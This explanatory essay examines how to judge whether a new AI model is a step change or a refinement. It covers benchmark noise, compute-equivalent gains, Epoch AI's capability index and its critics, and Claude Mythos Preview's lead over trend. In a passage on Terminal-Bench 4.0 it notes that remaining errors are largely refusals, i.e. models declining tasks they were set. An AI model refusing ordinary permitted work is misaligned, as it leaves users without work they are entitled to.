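# Telling a step change in AI capability from a refinement, and an architectural advance from a post-training gain

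## What counts as a step change, and where gains come from

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new large language models every few months. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers compare models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks such as answering science questions, solving competition mathematics problems and fixing bugs in real software. They usually release a new model with a table of scores, most of them higher than its predecessor's. Asking how big an advance the model is mixes two questions: how large the gain is compared with earlier progress, and what the developer did to get it.

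### Size and source

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a study of historical inventions such as the cotton gin, gives a workable way to measure the size of a jump, in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend.

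For language models, it is natural to measure a gain in months of progress at the earlier rate. A refinement is a gain of about the size the earlier trend predicts for the time elapsed, and a step change is a clearly larger gain, whatever the cause in either case. Suppose successive models have gained 1 point a month on some benchmark, and a new one comes out four months after the last. If it scores 4 or 5 points higher, it is a refinement. If it scores 12 points higher, it is a step change, because it has made a year's progress in four months.

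The verdict is only as good as the trend behind it. AI Impacts did not assess a point with fewer than two earlier ones, since there is nothing to extrapolate, and where the earlier points scattered widely the researchers did not treat a departure from the best-fitting line as a robust one. The choice of measure matters as well. (Percentages bunch up near 100, for instance, which is one attraction of scales that combine many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.)

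You can't infer the cause of an improvement from its size, though people often assume that a big jump comes from a new kind of network and a small one from tuning. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe a re-examination of a series of published improvements, which found that gains the inventors had credited to new network designs came from better tuning of the training settings. With equal tuning, the LSTM, a type of network hardly modified since 1997, beat the newer designs. A new architecture can also matter a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits the transformer, the design behind most leading models, with significant improvements in translation and image recognition.

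Post-training, which covers all training after the first general stage, shows the same spread. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent "reasoning model", a model that learns to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that reasoning models score far above the trend of other models on Mock AIME, a mathematics test, but barely above it on GeoBench, which tests how well a model can guess where a photograph was taken.

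| | Small gain | Large gain |
|---|---|---|
| New architecture | Network designs that lost to a well-tuned LSTM | The transformer, in translation |
| Post-training | Reasoning training, on GeoBench | Reasoning training, on Mock AIME |

The same kind of training appears in both cells of the bottom row, so "large" and "small" describe only a change's effect on a particular test.

### How a model is made and used

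Work on a model starts with its architecture, which is the kinds of layers in the network and how information passes through them. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention weights the parts of the input by how much they matter at each point. Between two releases, a developer might switch to another type of attention or adopt a "mixture of experts", in which only some parts of the network run on each piece of text. Outsiders can inspect all this in an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but mostly cannot in a closed one. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored 13 developers, gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic model information, a category that includes size and architecture.

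The next stage is pre-training, in which the network works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is the base model. A developer can change the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data, and with them the compute, which is the number of calculations used in training. Outsiders see less of this stage than of any other. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the same scoring, lists training data and training compute among the things companies are most secretive about. Independent estimates of compute exist for many models, but they may be inaccurate.

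Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A developer can repeat this stage on an old base model at modest cost, so two releases with different names may share a base. Outsiders often have to guess whether they do. Epoch AI treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training because Anthropic had described the newer model, with its long reasoning switched off, as an upgraded version of the older one. Epoch AI could not decide which of two models OpenAI's o3 was built on. The stages also do not always follow a simple sequence. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model partly on the outputs of an early version of R1, its reasoning model, and then built the released R1 on V3.

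Once the model is in use, the amount of reasoning it does before answering is a separate variable. Testers usually control it with a token budget, a cap on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may write before its answer is scored. This is the most visible of the five stages, because a tester can often set the budget and count the output. Epoch AI found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and that extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. The analysts attributed roughly half of the total gain to training and half to the longer reasoning.

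The last layer is the harness, the software that gives a model tools, manages its memory and calls it repeatedly. Testers can build their own harness and run several models in it, but a developer's published score may depend on a harness that nobody else has. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that measuring the best a model can do may require a commercial product such as Claude Code, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

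The balance between these stages has shifted. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts pre-training at 90 to 99% of all training compute when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone. The stages that a developer can change most cheaply and most often have therefore become more important, so readers can learn little from a new version number about what is new.

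### A capability and a score

A capability is what a model can do. A score is the share of tasks that a grader marked as passed in one set-up on one occasion, so it can change while the model and its capability stay the same.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which a model works at a computer's command line. The engineers kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same, and varied only the machine resources, in six steps from strict enforcement of each task's recommended limits to no cap at all. The score rose by 6 percentage points. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes, and the score stayed within the noise. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks it had failed before. In one statistics task, some models first install a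 large set of standard tools, and under a tight memory limit the machine fails before the model starts writing its solution. Anthropic advises distrusting leaderboard gaps of under 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

Chance alone can produce gaps of that size. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Faulty tests can also distort scores. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, while their ranking barely changed. Anyone who compared an old model's score on the faulty version with a new model's score on the repaired one would mistake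 the effect of the repairs for progress in the model.

A model can fail a task for reasons other than inability. In version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, the remaining errors are largely refusals and answers that ran over the token limit. Scores can also overstate ability, especially when the test questions were in the training data. Trying the model out doesn't settle the question quickly. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Goedecke recalls that initial reactions to GPT-5 were very negative, and that it took him three months of real programming work to conclude that the model was strong. That is one programmer's experience, but it suggests that launch-week opinion is weak evidence in either direction.

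Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation. The classic example is a change of prompt: a user asks the model to work through a problem "step by step" instead of answering at once. The weights, the numbers that training sets inside the network, stay exactly as they were. Yet on many benchmarks, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put the gain at more than a ninefold increase in training compute would have brought, at about ten times the cost per answer. Light training can elicit too, so it is often unclear whether a post-training gain is a new ability or better access to an old one. (Researchers test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem; pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.)

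### Compute-equivalent gain

The "ninefold" above is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow, without the improvement, to reach the same score. Davidson and colleagues define it in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute *C*, without the improvement.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the improvement.
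3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the improvement would need to match that higher score.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

Suppose each doubling of compute adds 2 points on some benchmark, and a new technique adds 6 points at equal compute. Three doublings would also add 6 points, so the technique gives the same gain as 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as much compute.

This assumes that every doubling adds 2 points. If the first doubling adds 2 points and each later one adds only 1, the same 6 points take five doublings and the factor is 32. If the slope is constant but only 1.5 points per doubling, the factor is 16. Because the number of doublings is an exponent, modest errors in reading the curve cause large errors in the factor.

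In practice, the curve relating compute to performance is unreliable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that such curves come from controlled training recipes, whereas the models people use have been through many kinds of post-training, and the gap between base and post-trained models varies by task. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often settled for a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times the compute, so the gain on those benchmarks was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in compute. For o1, Epoch AI fitted a curve to OpenAI's earlier models and estimated that the gain over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, was equivalent to about 9 times the compute. The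 analysts call their estimates highly uncertain, and they note that a very large factor can be a "purely fictional hypothetical", because there is not enough text to pre-train a model that big.

A compute-equivalent gain applies only to the benchmark it was measured on. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 times on following instructions but none on many other language tests.

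A large gain is a step change only if it came faster than the existing trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, and growth in algorithmic efficiency at roughly two- to sixfold. Together, these increase effective compute 10- to 30-fold every year, so a ninefold gain equals about eight to eleven months of ordinary progress.

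### Changing one thing at a time

To find the cause of a gain, a researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Anthropic did this in its experiment with machine resources. It kept the model, harness and tasks constant, so the extra 6 points came from either the machines or chance, and the statistical test makes chance unlikely. The common version in machine learning is the ablation, in which researchers remove one component from a finished system and measure how much worse it performs.

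Holding the rest fixed is difficult. In the LSTM case, the inventors had compared a carefully tuned new network with a less carefully tuned old one, so the architecture was never the only difference. Components also interact. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which reports many such ablations, found that improvements in combination can yield less than the product of their separate effects. For example, if two techniques are each worth a factor of 3 alone and 5 together, removing either one from the complete system reduces the gain by a factor of only about 1.7, so an ablation would make both look minor. The same study treats compute-equivalent gain as something that can change with the amount of compute, so a result from a small experiment may not hold for a large model. Lipton and Steinhardt, who urge authors to run ablations, concede that ablations are neither necessary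 nor sufficient for understanding a method and can require too much compute to be practical.

At the scale of a commercial release, costs nearly always prevent companies from testing each change separately. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies have little reason to spend that twice to learn which changes mattered. They want the best product, so they ship a new base model, new post-training, a larger token budget and a better harness together if they have them. Outsiders cannot rerun the training and often do not know what changed.

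The main substitute is statistical analysis of many models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and split the differences in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, into four parts: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods, and a remainder specific to each model. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of the differences. This need not contradict the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because most of the data predate the shift that report describes, and the compute figure is calculated from a model's size and training text, so it excludes long reasoning at the time of use. The model-specific remainder is also large. Among ten major developers, after allowing for compute, date and company,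 models at the 90th percentile turned compute into score 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. The researchers suggest fine-tuning, specialisation and experimentation as reasons, but the regression cannot separate them.

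## How the first reasoning models changed the trend

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Mertens and colleagues' data end too soon after that to show whether reasoning models changed the pace of the whole field. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses that question by fitting several curves to scores over time and checking which one best predicted the scores of models released later.

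### Four measures and eight curves

The study used four measures of capability:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale.
- The time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI took its logarithm, because the raw figure grows roughly exponentially.
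- A mathematics index that Epoch AI built from answers to individual questions in several tests, from competition problems to the much harder FrontierMath.
- An index that Epoch AI built from WeirdML V2, a test in which a model writes machine-learning code. The model has five attempts to submit something that works, and no outside tools.

To each measure the analysts fitted eight curves, where *y* is the score and *t* the time:

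| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Two constant paces, with a jump allowed between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with a single break | At most one change of pace, at a date the data choose |
| Log-augmented | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gradual acceleration |
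| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Acceleration at a rate set by *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Ever faster acceleration |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Infinite score at a finite date |

A flexible curve almost always fits past data better than a straight line, so a close fit proves little. Epoch AI therefore scored the curves on how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, the analysts first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with everything that came later. They then added one more observation, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main measure, which they chose in advance, was the average error over the six months after each cut-off.

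They also prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of models can create a false trend. For example, if companies release models more often, a fit that counts each release as one point can show faster progress where there is none. One version avoids this by drawing a line between successive record scores and taking a value from it for every day. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

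The study found strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across the three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best.

On each of the three accelerating measures, however, several other upward-bending curves also predicted well, and most of them have no break. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it sped up in one step when reasoning models arrived. The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, since someone drawing trend lines in June 2024 could not have known that a second kind of model was coming.

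### A jump and a steeper line

The reasoning split allows two kinds of change. In a level shift, the line jumps and then continues at its old slope, so the new models keep a constant lead. In a slope change, the line gets steeper, and the lead grows as long as the new slope lasts.

Epoch AI later measured the ECI trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models separately, using data from 1 September 2026. Each trend line runs through the models that set a record for their type when they came out. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6.

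| Date | Non-reasoning line | Reasoning line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 |
| February 2025 | 135.6 | 143.8 | 8.3 |
| June 2026 | 143.7 (extended) | 162.0 | 18.2 |

The initial gap of 4.7 points is the level shift, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. Epoch AI ends the non-reasoning line in February 2025. If that line had continued unchanged, the gap would have reached about 18 points by June 2026, with roughly three quarters of it due to the steeper slope.

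The slope also changes what counts as a step change. A model that beats a four-month-old record by 5 points is far above a trend of 6 points a year, which predicts a gain of 2. The same model is a refinement if the trend is 14 points a year, which predicts a gain of 4.7. A reader who judges 2026 releases by the pace of 2023 will therefore mistake many refinements for step changes.

The first reasoning models were less of a break than the lines suggest. o1-mini scored 136.6, and Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a new non-reasoning record at that date runs from about 127 to 138. The full o1, released that December, scored 142.7 against an interval of 129 to 139, so it was the first to land clearly outside. (Epoch AI drew these intervals afterwards, with data up to February 2025, so they are not forecasts that anyone made at the time.)

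### When the trend changed

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data to December 2025, dated the change to 8 April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was on sale. It fitted two line segments to the record scores of all models together and found that the rate of improvement rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the date was wide, from March 2023 to August 2024, but it ended before o1-preview was released.

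Part of the explanation is that the analysis required the two segments to meet, so it could not represent a jump. The newer reasoning line, if extended backwards, crosses the non-reasoning line in about February 2024. If the true pattern were a jump in September followed by a steeper climb, this kind of fit would therefore tend to put the bend several months too early.

There is also some sign that progress sped up before September. The record non-reasoning scores in Epoch AI's table rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The figure of 6 points a year therefore averages a slow period and a fast one, and in the fast one non-reasoning models improved nearly as quickly as reasoning models have since.

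That calculation depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 121 to 130. A slightly later version of GPT-4 scored 4 points lower, and starting from it would make the first year look much less flat. Still, the calculation is a reason not to credit the whole acceleration to reasoning models.

### Several causes in the same few months

Epoch AI is careful about the label "reasoning" because three things changed around the time the trend did. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning in post-training, models began to write out long reasoning, and the compute used for each answer grew. These changes arrived within months of one another, mostly in the same models, so a trend line can show that scores rose faster after that date but not how much each change contributed.

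The way Epoch AI sorted the models for the ECI figures makes it even harder to isolate the effect of reasoning. Up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it counted only seven named models as reasoning models. After that, it counted every model as one. The trend line for reasoning models therefore also reflects other improvements between 2025 and 2026, such as larger pre-training runs and better data. The 14 points a year is the frontier's overall pace in the period of reasoning models, and it can't all be attributed to reasoning.

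Reasoning and non-reasoning models can be compared side by side only from September 2024 to February 2025, and only two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, set records in that period. Both differ from the non-reasoning models of the time in all three respects at once, so this comparison can't separate the causes. That requires experiments that start from one fixed base model, or estimates for matched pairs such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

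The acceleration may also be narrower than a "general" index suggests. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics. There, a program can check answers automatically by running tests on code or comparing final numbers. Reinforcement learning depends on such scoring, and developers have openly focused on these fields. Progress on work that is harder to check, such as legal advice or essays, may not have sped up as much.

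WeirdML V2 partly fits this account. It is a programming test with checkable results, so reinforcement learning could in principle help, but Epoch AI suggests that the test's tight limits on attempts and tools are unlike the conditions under which developers have been training their models. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of slope might not have shown up.

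### Where a point on the ECI comes from

All the ECI figures assume that a point means the same thing at 130 as at 160. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation behind the points:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%.

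With α = 1, the equation converts scores into distances as follows:

- A model that scores 27% is 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(−1) = 0.27.
- A model that scores 50% is level with it, because σ(0) = 0.50.
- A model that scores 88% is 2 units above it, because σ(2) = 0.88.

The step from 27% to 50% is therefore 1 unit, and the step from 50% to 88% is 2. Each percentage point counts for more near the ends of the scale, so going from 88% to 95% is 1 unit, the same as going from 50% to 73%.

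On a benchmark with a steeper slope, a model needs a smaller gain in capability to cover the same range of scores. On the ECI scale, Epoch AI gives WeirdML a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and less than a year on ARC-AGI. A sudden rise on a single steep benchmark is therefore compatible with steady progress on the index.

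Epoch AI estimates *C*, *D* and α together by finding the values that best reproduce the table of scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute. Because the equation depends only on differences, the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### Lewis's objection to the scale

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that such points cannot support claims about pace. His argument, which he published in August, runs roughly like this:

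1. To say that progress sped up, or that a jump was large, you need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount, as one degree Celsius does.
2. Benchmarks give an order and little more. If one pupil scores 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to say 50% better.
3. The ECI gets the size of its intervals from an assumption, namely that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, merely shifted and stretched.
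4. The set of benchmarks changes along with the models, because designers want tests that separate the models of the day.
5. METR's set of tasks has a similar change built into it, at about the score where the time horizon starts to rise faster.
6. The ECI and METR's time horizon may therefore agree on an acceleration in 2024 because both contain the same distortion.

The third premise is less damaging than it first sounds, as Lewis himself says, because the choice of S-shaped curve hardly matters. He cites a test in which the logistic curve and a clipped straight line fitted the benchmark data about equally well, and he finds that ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranking. The problem is the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve. It is hard to see why going from 88% to 95% should mean as much as going from 50% to 73% on chess puzzles, science questions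 and coding tasks alike. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

The fourth premise is the main challenge to Epoch AI's finding. Suppose models' knowledge improves by 6 points a year and their reasoning by 14. An index made up mostly of knowledge tests rises by about 6 points a year. If designers switch to reasoning tests in 2024, the index starts to rise by about 14 points a year, although neither skill is improving faster than before. Lewis notes that many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. He also found that they separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older benchmarks.

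Lewis's account predicts steeper slopes, but they could have other causes. The new tests may distinguish between models more sharply, and the index may be correctly allowing for that. Or the old tests' slopes may look shallow because most models now score near the maximum. He raises both possibilities and calls his evidence "far from conclusive".

Lewis proposes a more specific mechanism for METR's time horizon. The easiest quarter of the tasks are mostly single short actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs with many steps. Small gains in reliability on single steps become large gains on long jobs. For example, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step job about 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it about 67% of the time. A steady improvement would therefore look faster once models had passed the easy quarter, and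 Lewis finds the bend in METR's scores at about that point.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, reports that its capability scores predict METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.753, so they account for about three quarters of the variation. But if Lewis is right, this correlation isn't independent confirmation. An earlier essay, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, makes the same point about benchmarks generally, arguing that 20 benchmarks with the same trend may be closer to 3 pieces of evidence than 20.

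Progress on WeirdML V2, a single fixed test, did not speed up. Lewis treats the test as a rough control for his hypothesis, because the acceleration disappeared when the measure stayed the same. But Epoch AI's explanation, that developers have not trained models for such conditions, predicts the same result. Telling the two explanations apart would require a single test of mathematics or ordinary programming that had stayed unchanged since well before 2024 and on which scores were still far below the maximum.

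### What the order alone can show

Suppose Lewis is right and the ECI gives only an order. Some of the findings about reasoning models still stand, because stretching or squeezing the scale cannot change which of two models is ahead. o1 ranks above every model in Epoch AI's non-reasoning series, including GPT-4.5, which came out ten weeks later, and the 90% intervals of the two do not overlap. (A different mix of tests could still change the order, so this is not proof that o1 was better at everything.)

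Leads measured in time are also meaningful, because a month is the same length however the points are scaled. o1-mini came out in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model scored higher until GPT-4.5 in late February 2025, more than five months later. However, o1-mini's score is uncertain enough that an earlier model may have matched it. This table doesn't show how long o1's lead lasted, because Epoch AI stopped sorting models into two types before any model in the non-reasoning series caught up.

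By the same reasoning, the level shift was real, but its measured size depends on the scale. In the months when developers were releasing both reasoning and non-reasoning models, the best reasoning models ranked above the best non-reasoning ones. The gap could be "4.7 points" or "nine months of progress", depending on the scale used.

The slope change is more doubtful. The record non-reasoning models score from about 126 to 138 on the ECI, and the record reasoning models from about 137 to 162, so Epoch AI measured the two slopes on almost entirely different parts of the scale. Comparing them requires assuming that a point represents as much capability in the upper part as in the lower part. For the two slopes to really be equal, a point above 137 would have to represent a bit less than half as much capability as a point below 137. That would be a large distortion, and Lewis has not demonstrated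 one of that size. But ECI scores alone cannot rule it out, because the size of an ECI point depends on the same assumption.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* takes the opposite position. It describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive at 100 and at 140, and it treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress. It also concedes that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. Lewis is unconvinced by the appeal to impressiveness, noting that the paper behind the ECI found that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may be twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people were less impressed by the move to GPT-5.

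METR's time horizon is measured in minutes, which are a real unit, and *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* counts it among the more natural measures. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months, and 6 points a year means one about every ten. Linear growth in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. But Lewis shows the problem with treating the minutes themselves as capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the step between these neighbouring versions would be larger than all progress from nothing to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept.

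Other replies have been more practical. One reader told Lewis that basically everyone who works on these measures already agrees with him. Another argued that engineers often start from imperfect measurements and ask whether they predict an outcome that matters, which a flawed index may still do. In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader argued that the index is probably the better measure of general capability because it draws on more varied data than METR's time horizon. Varied data reduces the effect of any one unusual test, but it doesn't help when the whole field changes which tests it uses.

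*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. On these measures, models have surpassed every group of human test-takers on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but are still behind human experts on fluid intelligence. Because their abilities are so uneven, changing the balance of tests could well move a single index, though this doesn't show that it did so in 2024.

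A more direct check would be to recalculate the ECI using only benchmarks that existed before 2024. If the bend remained, Lewis's explanation would be much weaker. Lewis considered refitting the index on earlier or later benchmarks but did not, because he expected the smaller amount of data to hide any change in the trend.

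## How far Claude Mythos Preview departed from the trend

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. It gave the model to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, to help them defend that software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks compared with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. It places the general gains above the company's previous trend, but uses the term "step-change" only for cybersecurity, specifically for finding and exploiting software flaws.

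### From points to months

The evidence comes in index points, hours and completed attempts, so it helps to convert everything into time. AI Impacts' method for historical inventions becomes, for a model:

lead = (score − predicted score) ÷ yearly rate

The predicted score is where the earlier trend would have been on the model's date.

Two ECI records fall on either side of the Mythos Preview announcement. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 Pro 158.55 points on 5 March and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.71 on 23 April. At 14 points a year, the top score should have risen 1.9 points in those 49 days. It rose 3.2, an excess of 1.3 points, or about 33 days of progress. (Another edition of the index has the two records at 157.9 and 161.3, which makes the excess 1.5 points, or about 40 days.) GPT-5.5 Pro set a record but was a refinement, since either excess is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The 90% interval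 for GPT-5.5 Pro alone runs from 159.0 to 164.9.

With the same two scores but the older pace of 6 points a year, GPT-5.5 Pro would be nearly five months ahead of the trend instead of one. The estimate changes because the yearly rate determines both the predicted score and how many points equal a month of progress.

### Anthropic's private index

Epoch AI's table has no row for Mythos Preview, so the case for a general jump rests mainly on Anthropic's private version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). Anthropic computes it from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores don't match the public ones. The analysts fitted two joined line segments to the record-setting Claude models and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 across the three join points they tried.

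The slopes quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the system card, show why the range is so wide. The pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the trend line bends at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it bends at Opus 4.6. In the second fit, the later segment covers two months and contains one new model. Any unusually good release would make that segment steep, so the ratio of the slopes is poor evidence of a new pace.

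The lead over the trend is a steadier quantity, though it is easy to overstate. The essay's "eight months" comes from multiplying the two months between the models by the highest ratio. The essay also gives an estimate of roughly six months of progress, based on scores of about 153 and 161 read off Anthropic's graph. Both figures include the two months of progress that the trend already predicted, so the lead is about six and a half months by the first method and four by the second. A comment under the essay quotes a more direct figure from Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line rising by 13.6 points a year. That is a lead of about five months.

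Anthropic tested the result by dropping families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break from the trend when it first appears. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could raise or lower the model's score. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which widens the error bars. For Claude Mythos 5, its June successor, Anthropic gives a 95% interval of 157.3 to 165.4. If the interval for Mythos Preview was about as wide, the five-month lead could have been under two months or more than eight.

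Others saw a smaller jump. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus read the model as near trend on the ECI. The writer Ramez Naam used a Claude model to help convert its score to the public scale and also got a less impressive result. However, *Over eight months of progress in two* points out that at least one score on his graph doesn't match the public figure.

### Which date counts

The public index includes a closely related model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as the company's first Mythos-class model for general use. Epoch AI scores Fable 5 at 162.48, compared with 161.95 on the trend line for that day, a lead of half a point, or two weeks.

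Much of the difference between two weeks and five months comes from the calendar. Moving a model's date back by a month adds a month to its lead. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, its partners had the model from 7 April, and the public had nothing of its class until June. Suppose Fable 5's score is a fair stand-in for Mythos Preview. (It is probably a generous one, because Anthropic told Axios that Fable 5 exceeded all its earlier releases.) The lead then depends on the date as follows:

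| Date used | ECI trend on that date | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February, first internal use | 157.9 | 3.9 months |
| 7 April, restricted release | 159.5 | 2.5 months |
| 9 June, general release | 161.95 | 0.5 months |

Only the February date would put the score outside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, and then by a fraction of a point.

Epoch AI dates the other models on the line by their release, so June is the consistent choice for a public trend. An earlier date would better reflect when the capability existed, but using one would require moving every rival's date back as well, and outsiders rarely know those internal dates. On a public trend, a company will look slower if it holds a model back for safety reasons and faster if it announces a model it is not yet selling.

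### A time horizon near the limit of the test

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubles every four months, it should have risen to about 17 hours in the two months between the models, so the 16-hour figure is almost exactly on trend. The lower end of the interval is below Opus 4.6's estimate, and the upper end would put Mythos Preview nearly seven months ahead of the trend.

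METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this result is close to the test's ceiling, which could hide a jump. Any lead calculated from "at least 16 hours" is therefore only a minimum. The result is still some check on bolder estimates. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the AECI jump into time-horizon doublings and arrived at 87 hours, well above the top of METR's interval.

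Anthropic's tests of AI research skills had a similar problem. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview beat the best human thresholds on all the automated tasks in its older set, as the models just before it had done, so the company stopped using the set as evidence that a model falls short. Scores with no upper limit still rose. On a task that involves making code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up and Mythos Preview a 399-fold speed-up in the same standard harness. But Opus 4.6 had reached 427-fold in an experimental harness, so on this task changing the harness improved the result at least as much as changing the model did.

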